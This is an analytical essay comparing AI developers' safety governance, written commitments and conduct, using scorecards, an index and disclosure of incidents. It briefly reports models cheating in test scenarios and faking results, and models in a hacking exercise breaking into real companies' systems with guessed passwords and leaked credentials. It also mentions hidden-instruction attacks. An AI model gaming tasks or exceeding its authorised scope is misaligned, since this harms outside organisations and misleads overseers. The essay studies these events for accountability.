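Two interpretations fit the record well. The obvious one is that companies put safety first when it requires little commercial sacrifice but compromise on it when it requires a lot. The more charitable one is that perhaps no model so far has been dangerous enough to justify a year-long halt, so short delays were the right response. On that view, Anthropic dropped a promise that it had never needed and might have had to break.

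The companies' decisions so far are consistent with both explanations, because engineers solved each problem within a few months, at least to the company's satisfaction. The explanations would imply different decisions if a developer could not make a valuable model safe in that time. The employees who spoke to Axios disagree about whether their companies already have such a model.

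## Do companies with special governance act differently from conventional ones?

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust benefit the public only if they make the two companies behave better than they would have under ordinary owners. Nobody can observe how the companies would otherwise have behaved. A rough substitute is to compare them with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which build similar models but have no independent body with legal power over safety.

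### Who controls Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board, whose members Google never named, and then spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. It also reported that Google had ended the talks about independence that spring. DeepMind remains part of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its shareholder votes.

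Meta is also an ordinary corporation. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has about 61% of the votes with only about 13% of the shares.

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023, and a month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, it was still describing itself as a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at roughly $250 billion.

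Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) did little to hold xAI to a purpose, because the people in control could drop that status whenever they liked. A majority of the votes is normally enough to drop it at a Delaware PBC. OpenAI Group is better protected, since it can't change its mission without the Foundation's approval.

These three companies are conventional in the sense that nobody outside management and the shareholders has a say over safety, but that doesn't put ordinary investors in charge. Zuckerberg could hold back a model for years at his shareholders' expense, and they couldn't vote him out. Anthropic's structure has become more like Meta's since its founders gained 50.1% of the general vote, although its trust still fills board seats that no shareholder controls.

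### Scoring what companies promise

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest score of the twelve they examined. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, divided among four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each subject, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment.

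OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 34%, and the three conventional companies about 19%. But part of that lead is circular, because the governance category gives companies credit for having special governance bodies, whether or not those bodies change what the companies do. OpenAI earned 90% on one criterion for having its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic earned 75% on another for having its trust. Without the governance category, which is a quarter of the score, the lead falls from 14.5 percentage points to about 10.

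G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with neither a trust nor a nonprofit parent, came third overall with 24%. It scored higher than OpenAI on governance, partly because it has a committee of senior managers for AI risk. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did the work, had helped G42 write its framework, so the score may be generous. Still, a conventional company can evidently adopt strong written rules.

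### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than companies' written policies. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

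| Company | Framework score | Framework score without governance | Index score | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 2.66 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 2.28 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | 2.01 | 5.6 |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 1.32 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second of the nine. But the graders put only 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared with 1.36 between Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind and xAI are both conventional companies, so something other than special governance accounts for the much larger gap.

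The index is also partly circular, because one of its four governance indicators grades legal structure directly. OpenAI scores a third of a letter grade higher than Google DeepMind in three of the six areas, including governance, and the two companies tie in the other three.

The remaining governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which any company can handle well whatever its legal form. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Google's policy about the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, while Google described much of its own only in response to the institute's survey. The graders also thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had treated dissenting employees worse than their policies promised.

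Special governance seems to have made no difference to whether companies kept their most expensive promise, which was to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the report as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The same four companies have also reversed earlier bans on military use, though Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract to keep some limits.

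### How well policies predict conduct

A written policy can make a company look more careful than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. An early draft of the framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and xAI left the limits out of the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model.

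Written promises can also understate what a company does. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind for its written framework but much lower in the index, which also counts testing, research and past incidents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less advanced models may find bold promises easier to make because they face less pressure to keep them. That could explain some of G42's score.

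How a company changes its policy may be more revealing. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils to oversee it. The third version replaced them with an unspecified "appropriate governance function" and let the company justify a release by comparing its risk with competitors'. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, or for xAI's decision to replace "would" with "may" in many of its commitments. Anthropic also weakened its policy, but it was more candid than the other two and explained why at length.

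### How the models behave

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a public comparison of models in December 2026. In 25 scenarios that gave models a chance to cheat, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting attackers who hide instructions in the material a model reads.

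The striking figures on cheating are only loosely connected to governance. Customers don't want a coding model that fakes its results, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to fix this fault under any owner. Flash is also Google's cheaper line of models, so its results may not represent Google's more expensive ones. Gray Swan's comparison ranks OpenAI first, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but the ranking would be more persuasive from a company without this tie.

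In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements to let the US government test their models, while Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs only in 2026, Pan reports in *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. This fits the idea that special governance makes companies more open, though OpenAI and Anthropic, as young companies, may simply have needed the government's goodwill more.

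### One contractor, four developers

An accident in 2026 was close to an experiment on this question. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, set up exercises in which models attacked fictional firms. The test network was connected to the internet by mistake, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems. Irregular confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same problem, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

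During tests in May, Google's Gemini broke into three real companies' systems. In one test, its target was a fictional firm that shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real firm's system. In two others, it searched the web for the target's name, found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

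Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company. Meta blamed an error by Irregular, according to Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

Special governance evidently didn't lead OpenAI or Anthropic to check the test network more carefully than the others. The companies differed more in how they told the public. Anthropic published its three cases on 30 July after searching more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). It began looking after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Meta confirmed its case to reporters on 5 August, apparently after The Information broke the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and promised a full account once it had investigated (Fortune, 2026).

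Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, about seven weeks after Irregular had told Google. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but saw no need for a public statement because Gemini had done no damage. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties have invited people to look for flaws.

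This is probably the clearest difference in conduct between the two groups, and it favours OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anthropic had more to lose than Google if a reporter had found the story first, because it has built its reputation on safety and was preparing to sell shares. It might well have published even if it were a purely commercial company.

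### Listed public benefit corporations

Companies outside AI have used the PBC form for longer. The insurer Lemonade went public as a PBC in 2020, and the glasses seller Warby Parker did so in 2021. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, was already public when its shareholders voted almost unanimously in 2021 to make it a PBC.

None of the three companies, Veeva, Warby Parker and Lemonade, is known to have faced a choice like whether to hold back a valuable but dangerous product. Veeva's stated benefit is to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which seldom conflicts with selling them software. Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells, but it began doing so in 2010, three years before Delaware created the public benefit corporation. Lemonade gives some of the premiums left over after claims to charities that its customers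 choose. In 2021 it gave about $2.3 million, less than 2% of its revenue.

The record of public benefit corporations shows that stock market investors will accept this legal form, but it contains no evidence about what directors do when the public benefit becomes expensive.

Research on benefit corporations has mostly dealt with funding and reporting. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that venture capital firms were willing to invest in PBCs. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had produced the yearly reports their states required. Neither study tested whether such companies treat the public better than similar ordinary companies do. Murray's result is still discouraging, because publishing a report is among the easiest duties the form imposes.

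### Founders, products and graders

The rankings are unlikely to be luck. If the order of the index were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two of the nine places. It is harder to separate the effect of governance from the founders' views, because people who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust or a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders would probably have spent heavily on safety research in an ordinary corporation too.

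DeepMind's founders wanted special governance and didn't get it, so DeepMind resembles OpenAI in its founders' concerns and Meta in its legal form. If legal form mattered more than founders' attitudes, DeepMind should behave like Meta. In the index it comes much closer to OpenAI, which suggests that the attitudes matter more. In the scoring of written frameworks, however, it is almost level with Meta. Perhaps concerned founders can get research and testing done inside a conventional company but struggle to secure binding commitments. This evidence is weak, because it is one case and because Google's advertising income leaves DeepMind with less need than OpenAI to earn money from each new model.

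Founders' statements are a poor guide to how their companies behave. The Business Times reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown while Zuckerberg argued against new regulation, yet Meta scored twice as high as xAI in the index.

Differences in products and testing also distort the comparison. A company that sells agents that can run code for hours has more ways to cause an accident than one that mainly offers a chatbot. A company that tests more also finds more to disclose, so counting incidents would penalise the most thorough developers.

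The graders also have views of their own. The Future of Life Institute organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and its index records whether companies endorsed it. One of the index's seven experts, Stuart Russell, had joined the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so OpenAI's second place is unlikely to reflect favouritism. The two scorings overlap because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to grade safety frameworks. Their agreement that Anthropic leads is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

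### A better comparison

A fairer test would compare how companies respond to similar warnings. For each important model, an auditor with the same access at every developer would record the planned release date, the testers' warnings, how long the company delayed the release and roughly what the delay cost. Researchers could then see whether boards with a safety duty delay longer than other boards when the danger and the cost are similar.

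Even with good records, it would take time to answer the question. Suppose testers raised 20 serious warnings at specially governed companies and 20 at conventional ones, and the specially governed companies delayed 12 models while the conventional ones delayed 6. If both groups were equally cautious, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 11% of the time. All 40 decisions would also come from only a few companies, so one unusually careful chief executive could produce the whole difference.

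Researchers could also follow a single company through a change in its governance. The founders and products would stay much the same, which removes part of the selection problem. Such changes include xAI dropping its benefit status in May 2024, OpenAI restructuring in October 2025, and directors chosen by Anthropic's trust becoming a majority in April 2026. But models also grew more capable over those years, and that alone may have changed how cautious the companies were.

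*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the auditors ask every company the same questions and publish the answers, outsiders will be able to compare Google's and Meta's release decisions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's for the first time. The results will be much harder to compare if each company negotiates its own terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their evaluators.
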